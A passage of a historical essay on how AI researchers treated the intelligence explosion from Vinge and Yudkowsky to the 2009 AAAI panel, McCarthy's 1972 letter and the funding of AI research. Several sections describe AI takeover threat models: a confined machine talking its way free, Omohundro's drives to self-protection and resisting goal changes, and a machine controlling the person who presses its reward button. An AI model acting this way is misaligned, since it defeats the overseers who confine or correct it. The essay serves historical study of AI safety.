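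Vinge wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge argued, would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines, physically or by rules, and examining their results before using them. Vinge replied that if you were locked in your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you did, you could surely, over years of your own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free. He argued that rules built into the machine's mind would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would build the unrestricted version. He expected legal bans to fail for the same reason.

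Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. Some researchers thought that single neurons did far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the hardware of 1993 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed to sustain it, and no runaway would follow. Good had offered no comparable test. Vinge's test was still weak, since hardware might keep improving for reasons unrelated to any approaching Singularity.

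Vinge spent much of the talk proposing research on "intelligence amplification", meaning systems that make people more capable. He suggested chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, better decision-support programs and software that helps groups work together. He thought ordinary computer science departments could do this work. He had hoped it would be clearly safer than AI, but admitted that on reflection he could not say it was. A slightly changed version of the talk appeared in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* that winter, and a copy went up on Moravec's web pages at Carnegie Mellon.

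### The mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

In the 1990s the discussion moved to internet mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and, later, SL4. Many of their members were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Muehlhauser describes a fairly tight-knit group of futurists, most of whom used these lists or regularly corresponded with people who did. His collection contains 18 forecasts from this group, compared with three from everyone in the two decades before 1992. People could argue on the lists for years without a journal editor, a grant or a university post.

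People in this circle usually credit the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to one of the participants, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. The institute was the nearest thing yet to the association Good had wanted, although it began with a different task. Burden and colleagues describe its original mission as building safe advanced AI, because of the enormous benefits such a system could bring. Yudkowsky already believed that, by default, the first self-modifying AI to surpass people could improve itself so quickly that it would potentially have "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

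Yudkowsky's early answer was to make the machine "friendly", with benevolence as a goal that it would keep refining from experience. He then proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agreed. Burden and colleagues point out that he left many questions open, such as how much agreement would be enough. At some point the institute stopped trying to speed up the development of advanced AI and concentrated on safety. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012.

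In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues restated Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, and were more careful than he had been about whether improvement would repeat. Each advance makes AI systems better at finding the next one, they wrote, but the easiest advances may come first, so later ones may take more work. They admitted that the net rate of improvement is hard to estimate, but gave reasons to expect a high one. If software was the bottleneck, as they believed most AI researchers thought, there might be plenty of spare hardware by the time somebody wrote the right program, and many fast copies could then run at once. They also argued that humans are "the first and possibly dumbest" species able to produce a technological civilisation, which would leave a lot of room for machines to surpass us. These are reasons to take a fast explosion seriously, but they do not show that AI systems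 would get better at finding advances faster than the advances got harder to find.

The institute was small and said it could not carry out all the necessary research itself. It hoped to start research programmes that others would continue, and it ran visiting fellowships and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which made it possible to hold an academic post and work on machine superintelligence. But the Oxford institute was for big-picture questions about humanity, and computer science departments had nothing similar.

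Even scientists who worried about human extinction could find these people too extreme. In *Our Final Century* (2003), a book about threats to civilisation, the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Kurzweil had become the best-known advocate of the Singularity, which he eventually dated to 2045, and was far more optimistic than Vinge. Burden and colleagues consider Rees's scepticism reasonable, because the arguments he had seen were speculative and lacked both a formal framework and observations.

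### Omohundro and the first AGI conference

A more formal argument appeared in 2008, when the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published *The Basic AI Drives* in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He had spoken at the Singularity Summit the year before. Researchers used the term AGI to distinguish work on broadly capable machines from work on narrow applications. The AGI conferences gave people interested in human-level AI a scholarly place to publish, though they remained separate from the field's main meetings.

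Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. A machine would have reason to protect itself, because it cannot achieve any goal if it no longer exists, and to acquire resources, which would help with almost any goal. It would also have reason to resist changes to its goal, because a later version with a different goal would not pursue the present one. And it would have reason to improve itself, because a more capable machine is better at achieving most things.

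Omohundro's argument filled a gap in Good's by giving a reason to expect self-improvement from any machine that pursues a goal competently. Good had no general answer to the story of the machine that refuses to design its successor. Omohundro's drives are also a clear example of Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions, and of how a programmer could fail to foresee them.

The argument depends on treating advanced AI as a rational agent that does whatever best serves a fixed goal. Burden and colleagues question this assumption because people, the most generally intelligent beings we know of, do not obviously behave that way. They conclude that human-level intelligence does not require such behavior, and they think it is unclear whether more advanced machines would fit the model.

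### The AAAI panel

By this time the Singularity had a popular following, and this attention brought the subject back into the field. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of AAAI, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008. He told the New York Times (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009) that researchers would sooner or later have to make "some sort of statement or assessment", because technologists and people worried about intelligent machines were growing more vocal. He said that something new had happened in the past five to eight years, and that some of these ideas resembled the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. Rees had compared belief in the Singularity to the same doctrine.

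In the panel's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) also traced the sense of urgency to non-experts, citing Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name as an example. They wrote that AI scientists themselves openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. The panel was therefore responding to growing interest outside the field rather than to a technical advance within it.

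Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including prominent researchers such as Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. Margaret Boden, who later wrote about the Serbelloni meeting, was a member, and so was Waltz, who had made one of the three forecasts between 1971 and 1992. The panel's terms of reference named Good and Vinge, but neither was a member. Nor were Moravec, Omohundro or anyone from the Singularity Institute. The members conferred by email and telephone for several months, then met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. The chairs chose the site partly because a 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA had been held there, though they stressed the differences between the two situations.

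The panel had three subgroups. David McAllester, a machine-learning theorist, chaired the one on the pace of AI, public concerns and control. Waltz chaired another on ethical and legal questions. The third, under Milind Tambe, was titled "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the programme entry for a public briefing on 15 July, described the subgroup's subject in the same way. In the August report it was called "Shorter-Term Challenges", and its findings dealt with privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and criminal uses of AI. The report did not estimate when any disruptive advance might happen.

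McAllester's subgroup covered the intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman wrote that its members had reviewed earlier writing on the possibility that computers would one day design computers more intelligent than themselves. They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that such radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists were comfortable, and directing attention to shorter-term problems. But its members agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable.

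Some panelists also recommended research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish the forms it might take. They thought technical work would probably clarify how likely each form was and what risks it carried. This fits badly with the advice to reassure the public, because if the term still needed a definition and its likelihood still needed study, the panel had a weak basis for calling the event improbable. Horvitz and Selman may have had good reasons for their confidence, but the report proposed sharing the scientists' rationale without explaining it. The report also gave no vote or range of estimates, so it doesn't show how widely the members disagreed.

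At least one of them disagreed a good deal. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported on his blog on 31 July 2009 that McAllester, who had chaired the subgroup on control, thought the Singularity would definitely happen eventually and might come within a couple of decades. McAllester expected computers to become easy to converse with first. Then would come an "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer improves itself and the improved version does the same. He thought machines would need this chain reaction before they could do everything people can, so he placed self-improvement before human-level AI, as Minsky had in 1966. Fortnow rejected the whole prospect because he believed that people think in ways computers never can. His post is only a second-hand account of a conversation, but it shows that "overall skepticism" could cover very different views.

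The meeting affected another member, Mitchell, differently. He told the New York Times that he had arrived optimistic about AI and convinced that the predictions of both Bill Joy, a critic of AI, and Kurzweil, an enthusiast, were far off. He left wanting to speak out more, especially about the vast amounts of data that companies and others collect on people's private lives.

The field did give Vinge a hearing on 15 July 2010, when he spoke at IAAI, AAAI's conference on applications of AI. In his notes for the talk, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), he kept the dates of 2005 to 2030 for the Singularity and called it "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future".

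In 2012 Springer reprinted the panel's report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, still in interim form, in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*. Vinge and the machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel contributed comments. Surprisingly, Vinge did not contest the panel's scepticism. He picked out points of agreement, such as the importance of better collaboration between people and machines. He thought this collaboration, together with continued discussion, was the best way to secure a good outcome. He added that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the Singularity as they might about climate change, because more and more people would take part in bringing it about, "mostly for happy reasons".

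Arel was harsher about the report, which he thought reflected the field's disappointment at its lack of a breakthrough. He warned that one might come fairly soon, and listed deep machine learning, which uses layered networks loosely inspired by the brain, among the promising lines of work. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level AI was plausible and to ask how long people would be able to control it, how to keep it from hostile groups and how it would behave towards people. He wrote that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

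## The view that it was too early to act

McCarthy made one of the clearest cases for waiting in a letter to Michie on 21 April 1972, seven weeks before the Serbelloni meeting. He accepted much of what Good had claimed and described how a self-improving machine might turn on its designer, but he thought nobody needed to settle any policy yet. Powell considers such pleas disingenuous, but McCarthy's reasons deserve an answer whatever his motives.

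Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal with McCarthy, held a similar view. In the early 1960s he considered what people would do if machines became smarter than them and started to take over. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he said this problem was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. He based this opinion on how unintelligent existing machines were and how hard it was to program problems of any generality.

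### McCarthy's letter

McCarthy listed eleven points to make at the meeting, beginning with the claim that people could probably write programs "more intelligent than humans in every way". Nobody knew whether this would take five years or five hundred, because researchers still had to make some fundamental discoveries and had probably not yet identified the fundamental problems. The work might need a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's.

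The earliest use of this range that Muehlhauser found was in a 1977 article, but the letter shows that McCarthy was thinking this way at least five years earlier. If Moravec was right that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade, McCarthy had also become less confident by the time he gave this range.

McCarthy then made an argument close to Good's. He thought science fiction was wrong to show robots and people as equal partners, because a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent "with just the next generation computer". This gain would come from faster hardware and wouldn't require the machine to design anything. But the practical problem is similar, since people would have only a few years between human-level AI and something well beyond it.

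He was less worried about what goals the machines would have. He thought that giving them human-like goals such as freedom or power would take deliberate effort, and that it would be easier and better to program them to tell people how to achieve goals within constraints. He expected people to devise adequate safeguards to ensure that they understood the consequences of acting on a computer's advice. He considered human motivation the largest unknown and wondered, for instance, whether people would still want to occupy the galaxy once they had full knowledge of the universe and power limited only by physical law.

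McCarthy wrote that a lot depended on how people built AI. He favoured working out the nature of intelligence first and then programming computers accordingly, which he thought was the approach most likely to succeed. The alternative was to build a system that improves itself without people understanding the improvements, which "may be dangerous if done without precautions and understanding". If the designer has a button that rewards the machine, and the machine's program makes it try to get the button pressed, it may be easier for the machine to control the designer than to please him. Wiener's machines did harm by carrying out their instructions too literally, whereas this one would do harm by controlling the person who judges its work. McCarthy added that existing efforts along these lines were "too primitive to be dangerous".

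He concluded that policy on AI at or above the human level "can wait till we know more about it". He argued that by the time researchers understood AI well enough to produce it, they would know much more about the effects of each policy, and could also ask the machine. Meanwhile, humanity had too many urgent technological problems to give up any method that might help. He expected AI based on existing knowledge to affect society much as other gains in productivity had, and less than home computer terminals would. He also doubted that the conference would be useful, and ended by saying that "we may just waste each other's time".

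In the letter, McCarthy speculated freely, even about the settlement of the galaxy, but he wanted to put off policy. Boden's phrase for his position, that it was "too early to speculate", therefore fits the letter poorly.

### Why safeguards might have to wait

McCarthy explained his reasons more exactly in a May 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*. He was sure people could keep AI from getting out of hand if they wanted to. But he wrote that there was "little that can or should be done about this now", because safeguards should be based on a better understanding of how intelligence works. He thought producing high intelligence was about as hard as using DNA to make an artificial animal that had chosen properties and bred true. He found progress in AI disappointingly slow, though no worse than in genetics before the DNA breakthrough. By 1974 he was comparing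 talk of how to use human-level AI to writing a recipe for rabbit stew without knowing how to catch rabbits.

This is a better argument than the one about dates. If a safeguard has to match how the machine works, designing it before anyone knows how the machine will work is probably a waste of effort, even if the machine arrives soon. In 1972 researchers disagreed about how it would work. Good expected a vast neural network, and McCarthy expected a program that people had written based on a theory. A precaution designed for one might have been useless for the other.

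### Stent's premature discoveries

In December 1972 Stent, in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, called a discovery premature if nobody can yet link it to accepted knowledge by simple logical steps. His main example was Oswald Avery's proof in 1944 that DNA is the hereditary material. Geneticists discussed Avery's result widely but could do little with it for eight years. Most people thought that DNA repeated the same four units in a regular order, so they could not see how it could carry information. In 1950, twenty geneticists wrote essays for the fiftieth anniversary of their field. Only one made more than a passing reference to Avery's result, and he doubted that Avery had isolated pure DNA.

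By then Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units differ between organisms, so DNA might not be monotonous after all. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80% of its DNA goes in and at least 80% of its protein stays outside. Geneticists could now connect the result with what they already knew, and within a few months some were speculating about a genetic code.

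Stent thought that people could also use the concept to judge current claims. Some psychologists had reported transferring a memory by injecting an untrained animal with an extract from a trained one. Few neurophysiologists bothered to check, and Stent saw no point in their doing so, because even if the result was true, nobody could reconcile it with what was known about the brain. He also quoted the chemist Michael Polanyi, whose theory of how gases stick to solids was ridiculed and took decades to win acceptance. Polanyi did not blame his critics. He argued that scientists need a shared view of nature to work together, and must disregard evidence against it in the hope that the evidence will turn out to be false or irrelevant.

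Researchers knew about Good's claim but, as with Avery's, did not build on it. Good's claim does not fit Stent's definition well, though, because AI researchers could connect it to what they already believed, whereas Avery's solid result made no sense in the theory of the time. McCarthy, for example, was confident that machines would match people because he held that intelligence is a mechanism and that a computer can implement any mechanism. His next sentence extended this to machines that far surpass people. Good's reasoning made sense to his colleagues, but he had no machine to apply it to.

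Stent's definition better fits the narrower questions of how quickly machines would improve and how people could control them. In 1972 there was no accepted theory for estimating how much harder each improvement would be to find than the last.

Even on these questions, Polanyi's defence of neglect works better for discoveries than for warnings. Geneticists who ignored DNA lost only time, because DNA did not change in the meantime. People who neglect a sound warning may find that it is too late to act on it. In *Postmature scientific discovery?* (1986), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg described the reverse of prematurity, using "postmature" for discoveries that seem in retrospect to have been delayed. Research on controlling intelligent machines would be a candidate if people already had the means to do it in the 1970s.

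### Good's reply and a worked example

In 1970, two years before McCarthy's letter, Good had already argued against waiting. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, he wrote that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be enormous, good or bad, so it was "not too early to entertain the possibility".

By itself, this argument would justify preparing for every disaster that has a small chance of happening and would be enormous if it did, and there are too many of those to prepare for. Good also needed evidence that the chance was more than negligible and a reason to think that early work would help. Michie's poll provided some of the evidence.

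The £4,000 that Michie asked for in 1973 would have paid for two years of study, so a twenty-year programme at that rate would have cost £40,000. About 27% of those polled expected human-level AI within twenty years. If we treat that share of people as a probability, and guess that such a machine would have a one in ten chance of escaping control if nobody had prepared, then the chance that people would need the programme's results by 1992 is roughly 27% × 10%, or 2.7%. The one in ten figure is a guess because the answers to Michie's question on takeover were in words, not numbers.

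Suppose also that a loss of control would cost £10 billion, which is very low for a takeover of human affairs. The expected loss is 2.7% of that, or £270 million. Spending £40,000 is worthwhile if there is more than about a 1 in 6,750 chance (40,000 ÷ 270,000,000) that the early results still apply when the machine arrives and prevent the loss.

In this calculation, the programme has no value if the machine arrives after 1992, because later researchers could then do the same work with better knowledge. This assumption favours waiting. The table below shows how the required chance changes if human-level AI is much less likely, or if a serious programme costs a hundred times as much.

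| Cost over 20 years | Chance of human-level AI by 1992 | Chance of useful results needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | 27% | 0.015% |
| £40,000 | 1% | 0.4% |
| £4 million | 27% | 1.5% |
| £4 million | 1% | 40% |

Doubts about the date are therefore a poor reason to refuse a small programme, though the date matters much more for the expensive one. Somebody who put the chance of human-level AI by 1992 at 1% should still have paid £40,000, unless the chance of useful results was below 1 in 250. McCarthy would have struggled to justify a figure much lower than 1%, because his own range for its arrival started at five years.

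Whether the small programme was worth funding depends on whether early results would last. If McCarthy was right that nobody can design safeguards without a theory of intelligence, the chance of useful results was close to zero and even £40,000 was too much. A large enough potential loss would seem to justify the work at any chance above zero, but nobody can tell a chance of one in a billion from no chance. Early work might also do harm, for example by giving people false confidence in a safeguard.

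McCarthy's letter contains evidence that some results would have lasted. His problem of the reward button arises for any machine that tries to obtain a reward under a person's control, whatever computer it runs on, and he saw it without having a theory of intelligence. Good had likewise seen that a clever machine could persuade people not to switch it off. But a programme run by the people at Serbelloni would probably have studied their own kinds of program, and much of the detail would have been of little use for later large neural networks. The auditing procedures and other remedies that Michie listed would probably have lasted better than that detail but less well than McCarthy's problem. A 1 in 250 chance that something useful would survive seems a low threshold, so the case for a small programme was good.

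Nobody had built human-level AI by 1992, so a programme meant only for the years from 1972 to 1992 would have had no danger to protect people from. But McCarthy and his colleagues could not have known that in 1972, and McCarthy did not claim to know it.

### What McCarthy took for granted

Waiting was safe only if researchers would learn what they needed in time. McCarthy assumed that understanding would come before capability when he wrote that people would know much more about policy once they understood AI well enough to produce it. Yet he had just described a machine whose makers do not understand its improvements. If that approach succeeded first, people would have the machine without the knowledge they had been waiting for. He dismissed the danger because existing systems were primitive, but that did not show which approach would succeed first. A stroke of genius would also give little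 warning, and by his own account the next generation of computers would soon make the machine far more intelligent than people.

McCarthy also assumed that people could trust the machine's advice about how to use it. He was not alone in this at Serbelloni. Powell reports that Green's outline of the discussions included "computer-driven filtering" and the "validation of new policy proposals", so machines would help deal with the risks they created. But a machine whose goal is to get its designer to press a button has an incentive to recommend whatever policy gets the button pressed most often.

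McCarthy could have replied that he had in mind a different machine, one that answers questions and has no goals of its own. People might well trust such a machine once they were sure they had built one, but they could not rely on its own answers to establish that. Good later considered the same shortcut. In a 1982 passage quoted by lukeprog, he wrote that philosophical problems might stand in the way of designing an ethical machine, and he did not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve them.

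In the 1973 memo McCarthy added that nobody would gain from producing an uncontrollable AI, even in a conflict between people. He thought the main danger was that "the bad guys" would use AI successfully. A country might still accept less control to get ahead of a rival. In a 1966 text that lukeprog also quotes, Cade describes a government that must either restrict the information it gives the machine and get worse decisions, or effectively surrender control of the nation.

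McCarthy also did not say what would show that it was no longer too early. Researchers could have repeated Michie's poll every few years and tracked programs that improved themselves, which would have required few resources and no theory of intelligence. Yet the poll had no known successor until 2005. The view that it was too early reasonably explains why researchers did not start a large programme in 1972, but not why so few of them returned to the question over the next thirty years.

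## The view that funding discouraged the subject

Funding may be one reason AI researchers did not return to the question after 1972. They depended on a few public sponsors, some of which withdrew money after researchers promised too much. Researchers who needed to look practical to get their next grant had good reason to avoid discussing machines that surpass their makers.

On this view, a few public agencies pay for most of the field. When researchers promise more than they can deliver, the agencies cut grants or attach conditions to them. Researchers who want to keep their funding learn to promise useful results within a few years. They stop forecasting human-level AI, because such forecasts remind sponsors of earlier failures. They also stop discussing danger, because a sponsor who worries about the research may stop paying for it. An intelligence explosion is both a grand forecast and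 a danger, so it would be a poor subject for a grant application.

### A field with few sponsors

There is good evidence that the field had few sponsors. Federal money made up the vast majority of US university funds for computing research, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Most of the money for AI came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which attached few conditions in the 1960s. Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

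In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh gives three reasons why AI was so exposed to the decisions of government agencies. A handful of laboratories did most of the early work, they needed large, expensive computers, and for decades they produced little with enough commercial potential to attract other sponsors. The field therefore depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was close.

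This last point complicates the explanation, because it means that dependence on sponsors can also reward bold claims. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, said in a 1982 article quoted by Muehlhauser that when money was hard to get, researchers became "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 specialists in Britain, many of whom admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funds. A shortage of money leads researchers to keep quiet only if sponsors punish exaggeration often enough to make keeping quiet safer.

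### What sponsors punished, 1966–1975

Machine translation lost its sponsors first. By the mid-1960s the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had supported it for about a decade. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up an advisory committee, ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), accepted that such research could merit support either because it was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to an agency's mission, or because it promised early savings or better performance. The committee applied the second, practical standard because the agencies had mostly been paying for practical benefit. It found no shortage of human translators. The US Employment Service had about 500 registered translators who wanted work, and its Washington office had no requests for a full-time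 translator.

Reviewers at the academy feared that all research on language might stop. Pierce did not want that, so he recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics. Hutchins (1996) wrote in *ALPAC* that the report nevertheless ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, and that for years an interest in the subject was "something to keep quiet about". This is the clearest case of researchers keeping quiet about a subject after it lost funding. But sponsors had paid for machine translation and judged it inadequate, whereas no sponsor had paid anyone to work on the intelligence explosion.

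ALPAC did not end ambitious projects either. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that could understand continuous speech. He did so against the advice of another academy committee under Pierce. Roberts wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words, but his own advisers persuaded him to accept 1,000. One system came at least close to the goals and may have exceeded them, but researchers and officials disagreed about the tests, and the agency did not fund the five-year continuation Roberts had planned.

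On 19 November 1969, amid concern about military influence over universities, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. (Haigh dates the legislation to 1973, but the National Research Council cites the 1969 statute.) ARPA's AI managers then had to justify programmes by their immediate military value. The main laboratories lost little money, but they had to write more interim reports and show more tangible results.

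In Britain, AI funding itself was under threat. In September 1971 Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, wrote to James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no expertise in AI, about a review of the field. According to McCarthy's review of the resulting report, the council was the main funder of British university science and wanted help deciding on requests for AI grants. Lighthill described his report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, as the view of a lay person after two months of reading and discussion. He claimed £491.40 for 39 days' work.

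Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain. He opposed the work, much of it aimed at building robots, that was meant to join the two in a single science of machine intelligence. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, showed that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, although he appeared to be independent. Haigh goes further, saying the purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Lighthill submitted the report in 1972, and the council published it the next year with replies from researchers. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain then dried up quickly.

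The effect of Lighthill's report in the United States is harder to establish. According to the National Research Council, the report led the Defense Department to set up a panel on DARPA's AI programme, and the agency moved money out of robotics and into work with a defined military mission. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had committed heavily to robots. But the computer scientist Saul Amarel said that the report "didn't affect this country". Skinner's *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (2012) credits George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director, with mediating between Pentagon officials and researchers who preferred to follow their own curiosity.

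Researchers who lived through these years had good reason to stop promising intelligent robots by a given date, but a less obvious reason to avoid the subject of danger. ALPAC objected to cost and quality, Congress to military influence and Lighthill to poor results, and none of them punished anyone for warning of danger. A defender of the funding explanation could answer that anyone who asks for money to guard against superhuman machines is also claiming that people can build them, and sponsors were tired of hearing that claim.

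### The boom and the collapse

Public money returned in the 1980s, largely because of Japan. In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and the leading promoter of expert systems, warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which restored much of the support AI had lost after Lighthill's report. In the same year DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme, committing $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an automated assistant for pilots and the Navy a system for managing air battles.

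The National Research Council's figures show how quickly American federal spending on AI grew.

| Federal spending on AI | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, including Strategic Computing | $105.6m | $252m | $274m |
| Basic research | $44.1m | $81.5m | $86m |
| Basic research paid for by civilian agencies | $12m | $23.5m | $35m |
| Applied research as a share of the total | 58% | 68% | 69% |

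Companies spent far more. Russell and Norvig, whom Muehlhauser quotes, say the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The computer maker DEC said that an expert system for configuring customers' orders, together with a related system, saved it more than $40 million a year.

The boom ended soon afterwards. Haigh's later column *How the AI Boom Went Bust* explains that companies bought expert systems to replace scarce specialists and then had to hire new specialists to maintain them. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff for this, and few other companies could afford to do the same. Cheaper workstations destroyed the market for computers designed to run the AI language LISP. DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned to high-performance computing. Its budget for basic information sciences, which included AI, fell from $35 million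 to $22 million between 1991 and 1996.

Researchers at a 1984 panel had already coined the phrase "AI winter" for such a collapse. Haigh believes the collapse that followed was the only real AI winter, and that it lasted two decades. He argues that the supposed winter of the 1970s hit a few famous laboratories whose members later wrote the histories.

### Michie's change of title

The best evidence that fear of losing funding changed what researchers said about danger comes from Powell's work on the Serbelloni meeting. In April 1971 Michie planned to call the meeting "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher". He wanted to discuss "possible threats to man", including unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's opinion of their own intellect. He did not suggest that participants identify any benefits.

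By June 1972 the title referred to the "social implications" of the research. The terms of reference now covered good applications as well as bad ones, and Green's outline listed roughly as many benefits as risks. The benefits included computer aids for artists, composers and writers, and a "major (overwhelming) contribution" to scientific understanding. Powell argues that the new title shifted the discussion from what researchers ought to do to predictions, which could be optimistic.

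Lighthill began his review between these two dates, and Michie saw the danger to his laboratory. He wrote in February 1972 that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it", and tried to put him in touch with American researchers. Powell concludes that the participants were disingenuous when they called the subject premature. She thinks they were partly protecting their funding and partly acting on their own political speculation about the future. She is more cautious about Lighthill's part in the change of agenda, saying only that his report "might have influenced" Michie's priorities.

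Michie may simply have borrowed the phrase "social implications" for the new title from Gregory's paper "Social implications of intelligent machines", which he had used to justify the meeting to the Rockefeller Foundation. Jacob Bronowski, one of the experts the foundation consulted, gave his opinion of it on 26 June 1971, so Michie had the phrase about three months before the letter from Flowers that Agar cites at the start of the Lighthill affair, which dates from 20 September. Pressure on his laboratory is a more plausible reason for adding the benefits, although people who had devoted their careers to AI would have needed little pressure to list its advantages.

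Powell does not apply the funding explanation to everyone at the meeting. She attributes McCarthy's wish to wait largely to his optimism about AI, because he expected AI to help people choose between policies. Seven of the ten official participants worked in the United States or Japan, where the Science Research Council had no control over their funding. Five of the ten worked for private companies. The Americans at universities had reason to worry about the Mansfield Amendment, but Powell's evidence of fears about funding comes mainly from Michie's letters.

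If Michie had that fear, it did not silence him. He had read Lighthill's report by August 1972, yet in February 1973 he described the dangers, and his poll on machine takeover, in *Nature*. That same year he applied for money to study the subject further. He still wanted money from the council at the time, since his published reply to Lighthill asked for more to spend on computers. Fear for his funding may have led him to give the benefits more space, but he went on discussing the dangers in public while that funding was at stake.

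### Good years and bad years

If funding determined what researchers discussed, recursive self-improvement should have faded as a subject in lean years and returned in prosperous ones. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He thought the promise of important applications had sustained funding despite the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report. Figures that Haigh collected support his account, showing that membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Yet Muehlhauser's collection contains only three forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, a period that includes the whole boom.

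The subject returned when money was short. Russell and Norvig discussed what would happen if AI succeeded in their 1995 textbook, and AAAI convened its panel in 2008, both during the two-decade slump that Haigh describes. This timing is nearly the opposite of what the funding explanation predicts.

A better version of the explanation is based on the conditions attached to the money. ARPA placed few conditions on researchers in the 1960s, when Minsky was writing about self-improving programs. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, later wrote that if AI was a servant of the military, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master". The agency became stricter after 1969, and the founders made fewer predictions in the following years, so this version fits the start of the silence well.

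The funding explanation fits the 1980s less well. The Mansfield Amendment applied only to the Defense Department, and civilian agencies nearly tripled their spending on basic AI research between 1984 and 1988, to $35 million. One per cent of that would have been $350,000 a year, enough for a small group studying the consequences of human-level AI. The National Research Council warns that such budget categories are somewhat arbitrary, and civilian agencies had practical missions too. But researchers had more freedom in this part of the budget, and there is no sign that they used that freedom to take up Good's argument.

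Researchers may also have kept quiet during the boom because they remembered earlier punishments. A historian quoted by Muehlhauser reports that in the 1980s some older researchers warned younger colleagues against claiming too much. This explanation is plausible, but comparing funding levels cannot test it, because a fear that lasted through good years and bad would have kept researchers quiet whatever sponsors did.

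Researchers could also have become more cautious for reasons other than fear of sponsors. When the computer scientist Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, it was in a state of "explosive growth", and general intelligence seemed close. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, "the problems were looking more difficult", because methods that worked in simple demonstrations failed on larger tasks. This change of mood came in the middle of Nilsson's boom. In Muehlhauser's view, experts stopped discussing human-level AI as a medium-term possibility partly because they had learned from their own failed predictions.

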